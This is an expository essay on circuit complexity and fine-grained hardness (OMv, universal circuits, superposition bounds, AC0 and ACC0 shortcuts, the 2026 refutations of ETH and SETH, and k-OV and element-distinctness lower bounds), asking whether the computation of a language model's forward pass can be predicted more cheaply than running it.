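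*Faster Online Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (Larsen and Williams, 2016) gives the fastest known method for binary matrices. Its average time per vector is N² divided by 2^(Ω(√log N)), where Ω hides a constant factor. This speedup is greater than any power of log N but less than N^ε for any fixed ε > 0. The online matrix-vector (OMv) conjecture, which Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed in 2015, is that no method can achieve a saving of N^ε when N Boolean vectors arrive one at a time and the algorithm must output each product before it sees the next vector. *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026) gives the exact form: for every ε > 0, no algorithm with polynomial preprocessing time handles all N vectors in O(N^(3−ε)) total time with error probability at most 1/3.

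The OMv conjecture had not been refuted as of November 2026. Ko (2026), in *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems*, notes that the algorithms of October 2026 refuted three other standard hardness conjectures but not OMv. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, came closest by refuting three "hinted" versions of OMv, in which the algorithm is given some information about the vector beforehand, such as a list of candidates that includes it. Their method works when the vectors are very short compared with the number of candidates. It removes the support for some earlier lower bounds, including one on updating attention, but does not affect the original conjecture.

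OMv is a conjecture about data structures, and the lower bounds proved unconditionally in that area are far weaker than those it implies. Ko studies a related problem in which a machine preprocesses a collection of sets, receives the elements of another set X one at a time, and answers whether X overlaps with a given set in the collection. If the stored sets are the rows of a matrix and X is the vector, each answer is one bit of the product. For N sets, Ko proves that an operation takes at least on the order of (log N/log log N)² memory accesses on average, whereas the lower bounds that follow from OMv are powers of N. A proof of OMv would also have to take into account computation other than memory accesses, because Larsen and Williams describe a method that makes far fewer than N² accesses per vector if no other computation is counted.

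Running a language model involves both the online problem and an easier one. When the model processes a prompt, the vectors for all tokens reach a layer together, so the layer multiplies two matrices. At OpenAI's exponent of 2.25, multiplying N vectors takes about N^2.25 operations in total, or N^1.25 per vector. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before it, so the vectors arrive one at a time, as in OMv. The weights are fixed in both cases, so a predictor can preprocess them. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time preprocessing can reduce the exponent for every matrix when the vectors arrive one at a time. The conjecture does not cover longer preprocessing, which a cheap predictor may also use.

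Particular matrices may still allow faster multiplication. Anand (2025), in *The Structural Complexity of Matrix-Vector Multiplication*, proves that after about N² steps of preprocessing, a Boolean matrix of VC-dimension d needs only about N^(2−1/d) steps per vector, up to logarithmic factors. The VC-dimension is the largest number of columns in which the rows show every possible pattern of zeros and ones. When d = 2, the number of steps falls from N² to N^1.5. In a random matrix, however, d is around log N, so the method saves only a factor of about N^(1/log N) = 2, which is too little to matter. *Fast and simple multiplication of bounded twin-width matrices* (2026) gets close to N steps per vector under a much stricter condition. Repeatedly merging similar rows and columns must be able to reduce the matrix to a single entry with few conflicts at any stage.

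### One emulator for every circuit

So far each predictor has been specific to one function. A universal circuit takes a description of any circuit with up to s gates, plus an input for that circuit, and computes the circuit's output. Leslie Valiant built universal circuits in 1976. *Pushing the Limits of Valiant's Universal Circuits* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives the sizes of his two versions as about 5 s log s and 4.75 s log s gates, and later work reduced the constant to 4.5.

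The design starts from a fixed graph that has room for every possible wiring of s gates. Each circuit's wires follow separate paths through the graph, and the circuit's description sets the switches along those paths. *Universal Quantum Circuits* (2008) uses the same graphs and notes that, by a simple counting argument, the size of a universal circuit must grow faster than linearly in s. Circuits with s gates compute 2^(Ω(s log s)) different functions, so a description needs on the order of s log s bits to distinguish them, and the universal circuit needs gates to read those bits.

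The previous section estimated that translating a 7-billion-weight forward pass directly into gates takes about 10^16 gates. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 53, so a universal circuit for that size has around 2.4 × 10^18 gates, or 240 times as many as any circuit it emulates. A single circuit therefore can't predict every network of a given size with little computation. An ordinary computer avoids the logarithmic factor because it can look up each gate's description in one step, but it still evaluates all s gates. This limit doesn't apply to a predictor for one known network, because its builder can tailor it to the weights.

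### Features in superposition

A counting argument also limits how many separate things a network of a given size can compute. In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network recognises. Many researchers in the field believe that large models use far more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This can work because only a few features are active on any one input, so their codes can overlap without much confusion.

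In superposition, about log p neurons can be enough to store which of p features are active. Computing new features from old ones needs a much larger network. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute p output features, each the AND of two of q input features. Each list of p pairs is a different task, and with a fixed architecture, only the parameters can differ between tasks. A network design that handles every such list therefore needs, for almost all lists, at least about as many bits of parameters as the logarithm of the number of lists, which is Ω(p log p).

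If a layer computes a million output features, each from a pair of its 10,000 inputs, there are about 5 × 10^7 possible pairs for each feature. Listing the pairs therefore takes about 25.6 bits per feature, or 3.2 megabytes in total. If the parameters are 16-bit numbers in one square matrix, the layer needs at least about 1,260 neurons. In general, Adler and Shavit's lower bound for such layers is on the order of √(p log p) neurons for p output features, so n neurons compute at most about n²/log n features. Their proof makes no assumptions about activation functions or wiring.

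The bound still holds when a network may be wrong on a fixed share ε of the inputs, provided there is a large set of tasks, any two of which differ on more than a share 2ε. No single setting of the parameters can then compute two of them within the allowed error. Adler and Shavit use this to obtain Ω(p log p) again. A set of tasks that differ from each other on only one input would not work, because a network with no parameters could get every other input right.

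They also construct networks that nearly reach the limit, with O(√p log p) neurons and O(p log² p) parameters, if the number of active inputs stays below a constant. When no input feeds into too many outputs, the method gives each output its own random code over the neurons and sends both of the output's inputs to that code. If both inputs are active, the signal exceeds a threshold. Later steps remove the noise from overlapping codes.

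Adler and Shavit present the lower bound as a limit on compressing models, and it does limit how little storage a model needs. But it depends heavily on the order of the outputs. In the example, about 18 of the 25.6 bits per feature record only which output each pair belongs to, and a network that could produce the right set of features in any order would need about 7 bits per feature. The bound also doesn't limit computation on an ordinary machine. If at most two inputs are active at a time, a single look-up in a stored table indexed by pairs finds the one output that may be active.

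It is less clear whether trained networks come near these limits. Adler and Shavit report later work in which small networks learned the method of separate codes through ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model trained to compute ANDs of its inputs, but it does not test the parameter bound, because the setup restricts neurons but allows ample parameters. A 2025 workshop paper by Bhagat and colleagues concluded that a related toy model was probably not computing in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for training that penalises the fourth power of each error, which makes large errors count for more.

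### Typical functions and trained networks

Shannon's argument proves that most functions need large circuits, but it doesn't produce an example. Williams (2018) observes in *The Hardest Functions and How to Find Them* that finding the hardest functions appears to take a lot of time or memory. The known lower bounds for specific functions are far smaller than those Shannon's argument gives for most functions. In December 2026, Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reported that checking a list for duplicates requires at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower bounds for general circuits were only proportional to n.

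A trained network does not compute a typical function either, because training does not pick functions at random. If a network learns half the rows of a random 30-bit table perfectly, it will be right about 50% of the time on the other half, since the rows it has seen carry no information about the rest. Language models predict unseen text far better than chance, so their functions must be among the rare ones with some regularity. Training also favours some regular functions over others, as with the small transformers that could not fit parity.

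But a regularity does not necessarily provide a shortcut. The encrypted table is just as exceptional among 30-bit functions, and a small circuit can compute any entry using the key, but someone who has only the entries sees no pattern to exploit. Random weights also don't settle whether the function an untrained network computes has a shorter description. Almost no random 14-gigabyte file has one, but many different files may give networks with the same outputs. For example, all networks whose final weights are zero have the same outputs.

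## When does membership in a class give a shortcut?

In some classes weaker than TC0, every function has a regularity that, unlike the encrypted table's, anyone can use without a key. Membership in one of these classes is therefore enough to allow some kind of prediction. The results below differ in what they predict (one output, all outputs or an average), how accurate the predictions are, and whether predicting takes less work than running the circuit.

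### AC0 functions are close to low-degree polynomials

Linial, Mansour and Nisan (1993), in *Constant Depth Circuits, Fourier Transform, and Learnability*, proved that every function in AC0 is close to a polynomial of low degree. Write the output of a function f as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. Then f is a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way,

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x),\qquad \chi_S(x)=(-1)^{\sum_{i\in S}x_i},$$

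where S runs over all sets of input positions. If the input bits are also written as +1 and −1, χ_S is the product of the bits in S, so its degree is the number of bits in S. The coefficient of χ_S is the correlation between f and that parity. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so we can ask what share of f's weight lies on terms of high degree. For a circuit with M gates and depth h, the theorem gives

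$$\sum_{|S|>t}\hat f(S)^2\;\le\;2M\cdot 2^{-t^{1/h}/20}.$$

If we drop every term above degree t, the sign of the remaining polynomial is wrong on at most this share of the inputs. If M is polynomial in n and the allowed error ε is fixed, a degree of (20 log(2M/ε))^h, a fixed power of log n, is enough.

The proof sets most of the inputs at random and watches the circuit collapse:

1. Each input bit stays free with probability p, and otherwise a coin flip sets it to 0 or 1. A single 0 is enough to make an AND gate constant, so wide gates rarely survive. With p = 0.1, an AND gate with 20 inputs avoids a fixed 0 with probability 0.55^20, or about 6 in a million. The same holds for OR gates and a fixed 1.
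2. Suppose the remaining bottom gates have at most w inputs each. Håstad's switching lemma (1986) shows that each gate on the level above then becomes a decision tree of depth less than s, except with probability at most (5pw)^s. A decision tree reads one bit at a time and chooses the next bit according to the answers so far. Such a tree can be rewritten as an OR of ANDs or as an AND of ORs. Picking the form that matches the next level up lets two levels merge, and the circuit loses a level.
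3. Repeating this for each level turns the whole circuit into one decision tree of depth at most s, which is a polynomial of degree at most s.
4. If a share q of the inputs is still free at the end, then about q|S| of the bits in each set S are free. A function with a lot of weight on sets of more than 2s/q bits would usually still have weight above degree s. Step 3 rules this out unless the collapse failed, so the weight of f above degree 2s/q is at most about twice the probability of failure.

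Suppose a circuit has depth 3, a million gates, and at most 20 inputs to each bottom gate. With p = 1/200 and s = 40, each gate fails with probability at most 2^(−40), so the chance that any gate fails is at most about one in a million. The second round starts with w = 40 and uses p = 1/400. After that round, one input in 80,000 is still free, and the bound on the degree is 2 × 40 × 80,000 = 6.4 million. This bound is informative for a function of ten million bits, but not for a function of 1,000 bits, which has degree at most 1,000 anyway.

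Avishay Tal (2017) reduced the degree to the order of (log M)^(h−1) log(1/ε). For the same circuit and an error of 1%, this degree is about 2,600 even if the hidden constant is 1. The theorem remains useful for proofs about large n. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth for Hyperclique and Orthogonal Vectors* (Chukhin, 2026) uses Tal's version to prove new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits.

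Even where the bound is informative, the polynomial saves no work for someone who has the circuit. It can have around n^t terms, which is quasi-polynomial when t is a power of log n, while the circuit has only polynomially many gates. The polynomial is useful to someone who has only examples, because its coefficients are averages that they can estimate from random inputs and their outputs.

The guarantee also assumes that every input is equally likely. Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* that the standard definition of learning is stricter, because the learner must succeed with high probability whatever distribution the examples come from, as long as the test inputs come from the same one. Prompts are far from uniformly distributed. Readable text makes up such a small share of all token sequences that a polynomial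 could be wrong on all of it and still meet the bound.

The theorem does give a shortcut for predicting the effect of flipping one input bit. The average number of input bits whose flip would change the output is the sum of |S| times the squared coefficient of χ_S, and for AC0 this is at most on the order of (log M)^(h−1). Someone who already knows the output on a random input can therefore predict, without further computation, that it will stay the same when a random bit flips. This prediction is wrong with probability at most on the order of (log M)^(h−1)/n.

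### Parity has no such approximation but is easy to compute

The argument for AC0 fails for parity, which is in TC0. Flipping any single input bit changes the output. The parity of n bits is a single term of degree n, and no polynomial of lower degree has a smaller mean squared error than the constant 0. Random restrictions don't simplify parity either, because setting most of the bits leaves the parity of the free bits or its opposite.

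But parity is trivial to compute and not hard to learn. Someone who suspects that a function is the parity of an unknown subset of its n inputs can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the subset using slightly more than n random examples. So the lack of a low-degree shortcut isn't evidence that a function is irreducible, or even difficult.

A single threshold gate still has a low-degree approximation. Majority, for example, is outside AC0, but a polynomial of degree on the order of 1/ε² approximates it with error ε, however many inputs it has. The high degree comes from combining many threshold gates, as the depth-3 circuit for parity does. TC0 as a whole probably has no efficient learner, because it appears to contain pseudorandom functions.

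### Transformers with hard attention

Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, proved that transformers lie in AC0 if each head attends only to the position with the highest score. Such a head copies one vector and never computes a sum. With H heads per layer, a vector depends on at most H + 1 tokens and their positions after the first layer, and on at most (H + 1)^d after d layers, which is 27 tokens for two heads and three layers. The tokens' identities and positions take on the order of log n bits, so lookup tables can handle them as in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof.

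The last step is to find the position with the highest score. For each candidate position, one AND gate checks that no other position beats it. The whole circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates, because no step needs a threshold gate.

These transformers therefore inherit the low-degree approximation on uniform inputs. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) gives an earlier and more direct result. For any hard-attention transformer and long enough inputs, you can choose 1% of the input symbols and fix their values so that the output depends on only a constant number of the others. This is why such a network can't compute parity. But the constant may be very large. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, the count of tokens in the argument above is 33^32, or about 4 × 10^48, so it places no restriction on any real prompt.

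Current large language models use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. A single head can average over the whole input and so decide which of two symbols is more common, a problem outside AC0. Some trained heads put nearly all their weight on one position and may behave like hard-attention heads on typical text. The theorem does not cover these heads, because many small weights can add up to a large effect.

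### Evaluating a circuit on every input at once

The class ACC0 is AC0 with added gates that output 1 when the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of a fixed number m. With m = 2, such a gate computes parity (up to a NOT gate), so some ACC0 functions have no low-degree approximation. In *Non-Uniform ACC Circuit Lower Bounds* (2011), Ryan Williams found a different kind of shortcut for ACC0 functions, which computes their exact outputs on all 2^n inputs together.

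The method starts from older results of Yao and of Beigel and Tarui, which convert an ACC0 circuit with s gates into the form g(P(x)), where P is a polynomial with integer coefficients and g is a table that maps P's value to the output bit. P has up to 2^((log s)^c) terms, where c depends on the circuit's depth and on m. This is more than s, so the converted form takes more work to evaluate on a single input than the original circuit.

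The gain comes from evaluating P on every input. When the inputs are zeros and ones, each term of P contributes its coefficient if all its variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. So the value of P at x is the sum of the coefficients of all terms whose variables are all 1 in x. To compute these sums for every input, we make a table with one entry per input and put each coefficient in the entry where exactly that term's variables are 1. Then we go through the variables in turn. For each variable, we take every entry where it is 1 and add to it the entry that differs only in having that variable at 0.

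For P = 1 + 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂, the entries for 00, 10, 01 and 11 start as 1, 3, 0 and 2. The pass for x₁ changes them to 1, 4, 0 and 2, and the pass for x₂ changes them to 1, 4, 1 and 6, the four values of P. For n variables, the passes take n·2^(n−1) additions, however many terms P has. For 20 variables, that is about 10 million additions for a million inputs, or ten per input.

As long as P has fewer than 2^n terms, the total running time is 2^n times a polynomial in n that does not depend on s. Running the circuit on every input would take time 2^n × s. The speedup is large when s is, for example, 2^(n^δ) for a small constant δ. Williams used it to prove that ACC0 circuits of polynomial size cannot compute every function in NEXP, the class of problems whose exponentially long solutions can be checked in exponential time.

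None of this helps with a single input. The method takes little computation per input only when it evaluates every input, and a language model has far too many possible prompts for anyone to fill the table. The conversion also allows only one majority gate, at the output, where it can be made part of g, but a transformer's circuit has threshold gates on many levels.

### Counting the satisfying assignments of a formula

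Some questions about a circuit can be answered from its average output alone. A k-CNF formula is a depth-two circuit that computes an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most k variables or negated variables. Its exact average output on uniform inputs is the number of satisfying inputs divided by 2^n, where n is the number of variables. k-SAT is the problem of deciding whether this average is above zero.

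Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, recalls that a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer already solved 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps, which is faster but still exponential. Two conjectures by Impagliazzo and Paturi put limits on further progress:

- The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) time.
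- The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that k-SAT takes at least 2^((1−ε)n) time. In other words, as clauses get longer, the best algorithm gets closer and closer to exhaustive search.

Both are false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently gave algorithms that count the satisfying assignments of any k-CNF formula, for every fixed k, in time

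$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The exponent is a shrinking fraction of n, so it eventually falls below εn for every ε. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound that is still enough to refute ETH.

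OpenAI's paper contains two algorithms, and the one in its main text is slightly slower. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains that one using the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both clauses. We can't count the solutions to each clause separately and multiply, because the clauses share x₂. So we replace x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can choose. We then score each clause with a polynomial that is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't, multiply the two scores, and add up the products over all assignments. The total is 5 − 2T.

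At T = 0 this is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits into parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, so the line has value 5 at T = 0. The full algorithm does the same with polynomials of higher degree, and needs several values of T at which the formula nearly splits. Most of the difficulty is in computing the slopes, because a small change in T reconnects the parts.

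Anthropic's algorithm turns the count into a sum over K tables, where every two tables share a string of bits. The task is to multiply one entry from each table and add up these products over all settings of the strings. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm merges groups of tables and repeats the procedure on the result. Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent per shared bit by 1/√2. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^j and the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 2^(j/2), which gives the √log n in the running time.

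As they stand, these algorithms won't speed up counting in practice. Dias and Lima calculated that if the constant hidden in OpenAI's general bound were 3, the bound would beat exhaustive search only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables. They also worked out the constants for OpenAI's second algorithm on formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, and found that its guarantee becomes useful only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

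Majdoddin compares the proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods. On formulas with as many clauses as variables, proved improvements reduce the size at which the algorithm starts to outperform those methods from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420, which is still around 10^126. Majdoddin also estimates that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion can outperform them on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables.

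A method that is fast for a whole class can also take far more steps than necessary on an easy case. Dias and Lima show that one form of OpenAI's main-text algorithm takes at least 2^(Ω(n^(1/3))) steps on a simple chain of clauses. A method that works along the chain one variable at a time can count its solutions in a number of steps proportional to n.

In principle the algorithms apply to circuits of any depth. A standard encoding by Grigori Tseitin gives each gate its own variable and a few short clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. A final clause requires the circuit to output 1, so the satisfying assignments correspond to the inputs that produce a 1. But n becomes the number of gates. For a forward pass of 10^16 gates, the exponent in the running time is on the order of 10^15 even without a hidden constant, while the exponent for trying all 1,000-token prompts is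 about 15,000. The method beats exhaustive search only on circuits with barely more gates than input bits. Running any circuit on some tens of thousands of random inputs is already enough to estimate its average output to within a percentage point.

### The hypotheses that survive

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to an older conjecture, Stearns and Hunt's Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) from 1990. SH states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether a CNF formula of length L has a solution in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, since n log log n/√log n grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, which states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time.

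Many lower bounds that relied on ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent. For 3-SAT formulas whose graph of variables and clauses can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out algorithms running in 2^(o(√n)) time, and SH rules out algorithms running in 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) time for every ε > 0. Bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent do not hold under SH.

SH does not give the finer bounds that SETH gave for problems solvable in polynomial time, including some on the running time of attention. Many of those bounds were derived using the k-OV Conjecture, which Chukhin notes is still open. The conjecture follows from SETH but does not imply it. Another conjecture that remains open states that no algorithm solves formulas with clauses of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) time multiplied by a polynomial in the number of clauses. The new algorithms do not refute it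 because they need a fixed limit on clause length.

If SH also falls, Brunner and colleagues suggest the weaker assumption that satisfiability takes at least 2^(L^β) time for some β > 0.

### What the shortcuts have in common

| Class | What can be predicted | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0, including hard-attention transformers | The output on a uniformly random input | Wrong on a share ε of inputs | Quasi-polynomial, usually more than running the circuit |
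| ACC0 | The outputs on all 2^n inputs | Exact | A polynomial in n per input |
| k-CNF formulas | The average over all inputs | Exact | 2^(o(n)) in total, with a gain only at astronomical n |

Each of these methods depends on weak gates. AND and OR gates simplify when most inputs are fixed, gates that count modulo a fixed number fit into one polynomial, and a clause with k variables has few links to cut. Each method also solves an easier problem than computing the exact output on one chosen input, by tolerating errors, spreading the work over every input, or returning a single average. A forward pass with softmax attention has stronger gates, and a language model's user wants its answer to one particular prompt.

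## Can a particular function be shown to have no shortcut?

Shannon's counting argument doesn't identify any function that needs a large circuit. Showing that a particular function has no shortcut requires ruling out every small circuit that might compute it. Researchers can do this for some functions if the circuits are weak enough. A search problem called k-Orthogonal Vectors is the clearest example of a function that belongs to a small circuit class but can't be computed by a much smaller circuit of the same class.

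### A search that shallow circuits cannot shorten

The input to k-Orthogonal Vectors (k-OV) is k lists of n binary vectors, each with d coordinates. The question is whether one can choose a vector from each list so that no coordinate is 1 in all of them. Suppose k is 2, the first list contains 1101 and 0110, and the second contains 1010 and 1001. Choosing 1101 and 1010 fails because both have a 1 in the first position. But 0110 and 1001 have no 1 in the same position, so the answer is yes.

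A circuit can solve k-OV by checking every choice of vectors. For each pair in the example, four OR gates check the four coordinates, and each outputs 1 if at least one of the two vectors has a 0 there. An AND gate combines the four results, and a final OR gate checks whether any pair passed. With four pairs, the circuit has 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 gates and depth 3. The general circuit has n^k(d + 1) + 1 gates, which is polynomial in the length of the input for any fixed k, so k-OV is in AC0. But for ten lists of 1,000 vectors with 100 coordinates, which take up only a million bits, the circuit has about 10^32 gates.

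In November 2026, Chukhin proved that extra layers hardly help. For every fixed depth, every fixed k and every ε > 0, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that solves k-OV needs at least

$$n^{k-\varepsilon}$$

gates once n is large enough. The vectors must have at least (log n)^C coordinates, where C depends on the depth, k and ε. For two lists and depth three, Chukhin also proved a sharper bound, on the order of n² wires, which already holds when the vectors are slightly longer than log n. Exhaustive search uses on the order of n² log n wires at that length. Kane and Williams had conjectured a slightly weaker bound in 2019.

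Most of the well-known lower bounds for shallow circuits show that a function is outside AC0. Håstad proved in the 1980s that parity needs 2^(Ω(n^(1/(h−1)))) gates at depth h, and for decades nobody had a stronger bound for any explicit function. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) builds on work by OpenAI and Chukhin from the same year and replaces n with n log n in that exponent for three explicit functions. The bound for k-OV, by contrast, applies to a function inside AC0, and it nearly matches the size of the obvious circuit.

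### How the proof works

Chukhin starts from a different search problem. It involves m points, and some groups of r points are called "edges". A hyperclique is a set of ℓ points in which every group of r is an edge. If r = 2, the points could be people and the edges friendships, and a hyperclique would be ℓ people who are all friends with each other.

A construction by Choudhury, Limaye, Sreenivasaiah and Srinivasan turns this search into k-OV. It splits the ℓ points into k blocks and gives each list one vector for every possible block. Each coordinate tests for one way in which the chosen blocks can fail, either because two of them share a certain point or because together they contain a certain group that is not an edge. The vectors are orthogonal exactly when the blocks form a hyperclique. With 20 points, ℓ = 6 and k = 2, each list has 1,140 vectors, one for every set of three points.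 In general n is about m^(ℓ/k), so n^k is about m^ℓ. A small circuit for k-OV would therefore also be a small circuit for finding hypercliques, and the task is to show that those need nearly m^ℓ gates:

1. Make each group of r points an edge at random, with a probability just low enough that a hyperclique of ℓ points is unlikely to appear. Then pick ℓ points at random, leave the missing edges among them as variables, and fix everything else. The only way to get a hyperclique now is to add all the missing edges, so the circuit's output is the product of all the variables. This product touches all ℓ of the hidden points.
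2. Follow the product back towards the inputs. Each input describes one edge and so touches only r points. Somewhere in between, a gate must multiply two products that each touch at most s hidden points and obtain one that touches more than s.
3. Bound the probability that a given gate does this. The circuit does not depend on the random choice, so the hidden points have to fall in the right places by luck. Tal's theorem from the previous section implies that nearly all the weight of the gate's function is on terms with few variables. Those terms touch few of the m points, so they rarely cover more than s random ones. The probability is at most about m^(−s), times a correction for the edges involved.
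4. Some gate has to succeed in almost every random trial, so the number of gates times this probability must be at least about 1. With the best choice of s, this gives roughly m^(cℓ) gates, where c = (1 − 1/r) r^(−1/(r−1)).

For r = 2, c is only 1/4, so ordinary friendships would give a bound of about n^(k/4). The constant rises to 0.70 for r = 10 and 0.945 for r = 100, and tends to 1 as r grows. A larger r also needs more coordinates, on the order of m^r, so the required vector length depends on ε.

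The regularity that makes every AC0 function close to a low-degree polynomial also prevents AC0 circuits from searching much faster than brute force.

### Where the bound stops

The bound applies to predictors that must be correct on every input. A predictor that may err on some inputs can need far less computation. If two lists each contain 1,000 vectors of 100 bits, with every bit set by a fair coin flip, then a given pair with one vector from each list is orthogonal with probability (3/4)^100. There are a million such pairs, so the chance that at least one is orthogonal is at most about 3 in 10 million. A predictor that always answers "no" is almost never wrong on such inputs and needs no computation.

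It also covers only AND, OR and NOT gates, and algorithms that use other operations can beat exhaustive search on closely related problems. To find k people who are all friends with each other in a group of n, exhaustive search tries about n^k sets. According to Chukhin, an algorithm by Nešetřil and Poljak does it in about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. With OpenAI's value of 2.25 for ω, this is n^(0.75k), so for k = 12 the exponent falls from 12 to 9. The algorithm relies on subtraction and cancellation, which are not basic operations in circuits of AND and OR gates.

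The k-OV Conjecture is similar to the theorem but applies to ordinary computers. It states that for every k ≥ 2 and ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves k-OV with c log n coordinates in n^(k−ε) time. The refutation of SETH removed the main reason to believe the conjecture but left it open, even for two lists. The best known algorithm for two lists, by Abboud, Williams and Yu, takes n^(2−1/O(log c)) time, so its advantage over exhaustive search shrinks as the vectors get longer. A proof of the conjecture would imply stronger circuit lower bounds than any known when Chukhin wrote.

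### Threshold circuits

Lower bounds are much weaker for threshold circuits, such as those in the theorem about transformers. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that threshold circuits of depth h need at least n^(1+δ) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where δ is positive but shrinks exponentially as h grows. Real networks have depths in the hundreds, where this bound is practically n, the number of wires needed just to read the input. Parity has threshold circuits of roughly that size, so a stronger bound would have to be for a different function.

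More is known about depth-two threshold circuits. Kane and Williams found an explicit function that needs n^2.5 wires, up to logarithmic factors, even if the circuit may make many errors. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR*, raised the bound to n³/log¹² n for another function. A depth-two threshold circuit with fewer wires than that, up to a constant factor, cannot agree with the function noticeably more often than a coin flip would. But the only known way to compute this function takes exponential time and also requires answers to NP problems along the way. The logarithms also make the bound less than n until the input has about 600 million bits, even if the constant factor is 1.

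### General circuits

For circuits of two-input gates with no limit on depth, most known lower bounds come from gate elimination. If we fix one input bit, every gate that reads it becomes redundant, because a two-input gate with one constant input can only copy, flip or ignore the other. We then remove those gates and check that the remaining function still belongs to the same family of hard functions. If we can repeat this for nearly all n inputs and remove at least three gates each time, the original circuit had at least about 3n gates.

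Progress by this method has been slow. Li and Yang (2021) recount that Norbert Blum's 1984 bound of about 3n stood for more than 30 years, until Find and colleagues raised it to (3 + 1/86)n in 2016. Li and Yang then proved a bound of 3.1n for affine dispersers, functions that do not become constant when the exclusive-ors of some groups of inputs are fixed, provided there are not too many such conditions. This lets the proof eliminate gates by fixing combinations of inputs as well as single ones. In October 2026, Li and Zhong reported that a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam had raised the record to 3.5n. The record may now be higher, since *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a paper with a bound of 4n − O(log n). The 3-SAT paper's own bound, about 2.43n gates, is for the more familiar problem of satisfiability.

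For a function of 1,000 bits, 3.5n is 3,500 gates. A typical function of 1,000 bits needs about 10^298.

The first bound that grows faster than n is for element distinctness, the problem of checking a list for duplicates. It appeared in November 2026 as a step in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication, and OpenAI did not announce it separately. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), relaying a New Scientist report of 4 December, reports that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed the bound while reading the paper. Zamir thinks it may matter more than the matrix result. Williams calls the method a completely new framework, though he can't yet explain precisely how it works. Fakti.bg mentions a separate preprint, also from 4 December, that states a bound growing faster than n for the same problem.

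OpenAI's computer-checked proof is about tensor networks, which are graphs with a small table of numbers at each vertex. Each edge carries a value shared by the tables at its two ends, so setting all the edges selects one entry from each table. The network's value is the sum, over all settings, of the product of the selected entries. A vertex with three edges can represent a gate with two inputs and one output, and further vertices copy any signal that goes to several gates. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) formalizes this translation in Lean. A circuit with n input bits and s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 vertices, so a superlinear lower bound on network size implies one on circuit size.

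The audit gives the exact statement. Take a list of 2^w items with 2w bits each, so that the whole list has n = 2w × 2^w bits. For some constant η > 0 and all sufficiently large w, every circuit that checks the list has more than

$$\frac{n\,w^{\eta}-3n}{4}$$

gates. Since w is close to log n, this is on the order of n(log n)^η. Sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes on the order of n log n gates, so the remaining gap is at most a factor of log n.

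The theorem settles a question that was open for half a century, but we can't yet apply it to a circuit of any particular size. The proof shows by contradiction that some η exists but doesn't give its value. If η were 0.1, the formula would be negative until w passed 59,049, and it would exceed 3.5n only when w reached about 2 × 10^12, for a list of 2^w items. The theorem is a class-level result about how circuits grow, like the one that puts transformers in TC0.

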